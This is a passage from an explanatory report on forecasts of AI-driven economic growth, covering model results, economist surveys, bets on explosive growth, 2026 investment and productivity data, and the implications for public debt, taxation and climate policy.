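- Adding a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks cuts initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.
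- Combining these last two changes with workers who can't move to other tasks lowers growth to 12 percent at the point where AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

In their write-up of these results, Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little in AI, though they accept that the model could be wrong in important ways. Investment drives AI progress in GATE, so if the model greatly overestimates investment, it will also predict the acceleration too early. This makes its dates unreliable, but doesn't refute the link between automation and growth.

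### Forecasts, surveys and bets

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 forecasts from 2023 to 2025 of how much AI would add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, the lowest being Acemoglu's 0.07. The other two are an 18 percent figure from Korinek and Suh and 30 points from Epoch AI's GATE model.

The comparison is rough because the collection mixes TFP, labour productivity and GDP, and its two highest figures are closer to total growth rates than to additions to growth. The gap between the low and high forecasts is still informative, because the low ones mostly assume that AI improves a limited set of tasks, while both high ones come from models in which AI eventually does all tasks. An average of the 14 forecasts would match neither scenario. Modellers also don't always believe their models' forecasts. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's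 lead author, as saying he doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists and other groups about AI up to 2030. Economists give a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that economists on average give a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet the median forecast for American GDP growth is only 2.5 percent a year through 2030. About 80 percent of each group expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

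These answers could be consistent. Economists may expect firms to adopt better AI slowly, and a 14 percent chance of much faster growth would barely change a median forecast.

Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, then ran the answers through their model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, about twice the economists' forecast. The answers varied widely, with about 30 percent of respondents expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it and 49 percent expecting it to at least halve the time. The 5.3 percent figure also depends on the model's other assumptions, including a generous supply of capital, so it isn't the public's own forecast of GDP growth.

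Some AI company leaders expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push it to around 10 to 15 percent a year.

Moll has bet against growth of that kind. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side wins unless American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. Moll and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

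At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Moll's stake therefore shows only that he puts the chance below that, although he calls even 10 percent growth extremely unlikely. His opponents may need to think the chance is well above 20 percent to take the bet, because money would probably be worth less to them in a much richer world. In the extreme scenario, Moll's side would lose by about 2030.

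An earlier bet has a higher threshold but allows more time. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether world output will exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. Barnett also wins if energy use grows that fast, so the bet also covers growth that GDP statistics miss.

### The economy in 2026

AI's clearest effect on the economy so far is an investment boom. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by US Federal Reserve staff, reports that investment in data centres has climbed sharply, as have the prices of some of the things they need, such as memory chips. Together with higher software prices, these price increases have raised overall inflation.

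The effect on productivity is much smaller. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has added little to aggregate productivity growth, and that the pickup in recent years probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They find small and mixed effects on jobs, mainly among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They still think large and persistent productivity gains are likely as data centres open and firms learn to use AI better.

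The effect is small partly because most firms use AI lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing quickly. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives, found that firms believe AI has made them more productive, but that measured gains lag behind these perceptions. The gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, less from cutting costs. Executives may be too optimistic, or productivity statistics may be slow to reflect better products.

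GDP growth has also stayed within its usual range. GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). Financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI, and a research note from the Federal Reserve (2026) recommends watching whether the gap between markets and the wider economy narrows. The investment boom shows that many investors expect AI to be very profitable. It is weaker evidence that AI will transform the economy, because companies would also build this much if they were overestimating future demand.

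### How much the data can distinguish

The Anthropic scenarios were designed to match in mid-2026, so today's data can't say much about which is right. Combining their adoption curves with the formula above gives AI's approximate addition to TFP growth each year, in percentage points:

| Twelve months to | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mid-2027 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
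| Mid-2028 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Suppose someone gives the extreme scenario a 10 percent chance and the modest one 90 percent, and TFP growth in a single year typically differs from its trend by 1 percentage point. If growth matches the modest scenario exactly, the chance of the extreme one falls to 9.8 percent with data up to mid-2026, about 6 percent a year later, and about 0.1 percent a year after that. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek similarly expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI improves and spreads. A recession or another shock could delay the answer.

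Most other views also implied little effect in 2026. CBO's addition of 0.1 points and the OECD's 0.2 to 0.6 are too small to detect in a year or two. Moll and Imas expect "long and variable lags" between better AI and higher GDP, so weak productivity data fit their view. Even some people who expect extraordinary growth later expect only modest growth in the near term. Elon Musk has endorsed a prediction of "economic doublings" in the 2030s, but 24/7 Wall St. reports that his guess for 2027 is growth above 3.3 percent.

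The data count most against projections in which growth has already accelerated. GATE's default settings projected far more AI investment in 2025 than companies made. Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation also starts well above the actual growth rate. Data through 2028 would be a much stronger test of the extreme scenario, but only of its timetable, because growth could still look ordinary then if AI took over most work in the late 2030s.

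### What a small chance of fast growth does to a projection

Planners have to act before the data settle the question. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* argues that every budget and pension promise already amounts to a bet on some path for AI, and warns that governments could borrow against gains that never arrive.

One way to combine the scenarios is to give each a probability. Suppose a finance ministry gives a 70 percent chance to the modest scenario, 25 percent to the substantial one and 5 percent to the extreme one. AI's median effect on GDP in 2030 is then 1.6 percent, and its average effect is 4.8 percent. The extreme scenario accounts for a third of that average despite its 5 percent probability.

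The gap between the mean and the median widens over longer periods. The table extends the opening section's example, in which output starts at 1 and grows either 2 or 10 percent a year, but raises the chance of the faster growth from 5 to 10 percent.

| Years from now | Output on the 2% path (the median) | Output on the 10% path | Mean output | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
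| 20 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 17 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 117 | 14 | 5.3 |

The fast path does not affect the median unless its probability reaches 50 percent. The mean after 30 years is 3.4, which is not the size of the economy on either path. If fast growth lasted only 20 years and growth then returned to 2 percent, the mean would stay at about 1.4 times the median. The long-run mean therefore depends heavily on how long fast growth lasts, and forecasters know even less about that than about when it might start.

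An error band from the 10th to the 90th percentile would also leave out the fast path if its probability were 9 percent. Publishing the main projection, the fast path and its assumed probability separately would be more useful to planners than any single average.

Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* offers four pathways, in which the GDP of the G7 countries in 2060 ranges from 4 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The 8 percent gain is about the same size as the American gain in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, but the American gain arrives 30 years earlier. A government could use the four pathways to test an ordinary budget, but not to prepare for growth far above trend, because none of them covers it.

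### Taxes, public debt and climate change

Total labour income varies much less across the scenarios than GDP does. In 2030, it is 0.6 percent higher than without AI in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, 1.4 percent higher in the substantial one and 0.5 percent higher in the extreme one. Capital income is 3, 19 and 81 percent higher. A pension system funded by a fixed tax on wages would therefore collect almost the same amount in all three, even though GDP is a third larger in the extreme scenario. To benefit from the growth, the government would have to raise more of its revenue from taxes on capital or consumption.

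Public debt is a harder case, and the subject of Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026). The basic arithmetic is:

yearly change in debt relative to GDP ≈ deficit before interest + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt relative to GDP

Suppose debt equals one year of GDP, the interest rate and the growth rate are both 4 percent, and the deficit before interest is 2 percent of GDP. The ratio of debt to GDP then rises by 2 percentage points a year. If growth were 3 points higher and interest rates stayed the same, the ratio would fall by about 1 point a year.

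In the substantial scenario, growth rises by 3.4 points but the return to capital rises by only half a point, which would be very good for public finances. Korinek and colleagues caution that their model lacks the usual link between growth and returns, and that adding it could raise returns substantially. In the saving equation that Trammell and Korinek use, with η at 2, each extra point of consumption growth goes with a return 2 points higher. If the government's interest rate rose by as much, faster growth would make existing debt harder to sustain once it had to be refinanced. Higher tax revenue could still reduce the deficit, but a government can't assume that growth alone will solve its debt problem.

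Climate planners face a similar question, because a larger economy usually uses more energy. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In this version, AI raises productivity and automates work, but its data centres produce more emissions per unit of capital than the rest of the economy. In the model, AI also helps cut emissions elsewhere and protect people from climate damage.

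In DICE's own baseline, growth in GDP per person slows to 1.8 percent a year by 2100. Growth settles at about 2.1 percent in a scenario where AI resembles earlier information technology, and reaches 4.1 percent in 2100 in one where AI resembles an industrial revolution. Even 4.1 percent is far below any of the usual thresholds for explosive growth.

| With little climate policy | AI like information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
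|---|---|---|
| Extra warming by 2100 | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Yearly emissions in 2100, compared with 62 billion tonnes in the baseline | 76 billion tonnes | 111 billion tonnes |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| Share lost with the best carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |

On the faster path, warming reaches 4.2°C by 2100. AI would have to cut the whole economy's emissions per unit of output by about 90 percent to offset its own effect. These figures assume DICE's baseline, in which the world does little to cut emissions. Cheaper clean energy would weaken the link between growth and warming, but DICE has no separate energy sector, so it can't estimate how quickly that might happen.

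For planning, comparing policies is more useful than knowing the exact temperatures. A well-chosen carbon tax preserves most of AI's gains whether AI resembles an industrial revolution or information technology, so a government doesn't need to know which it will be before introducing the tax. But the best rate in 2100 is 557 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide in the first case and 291 dollars in the second, so Ye and colleagues' results support a tax that governments can raise if growth speeds up.
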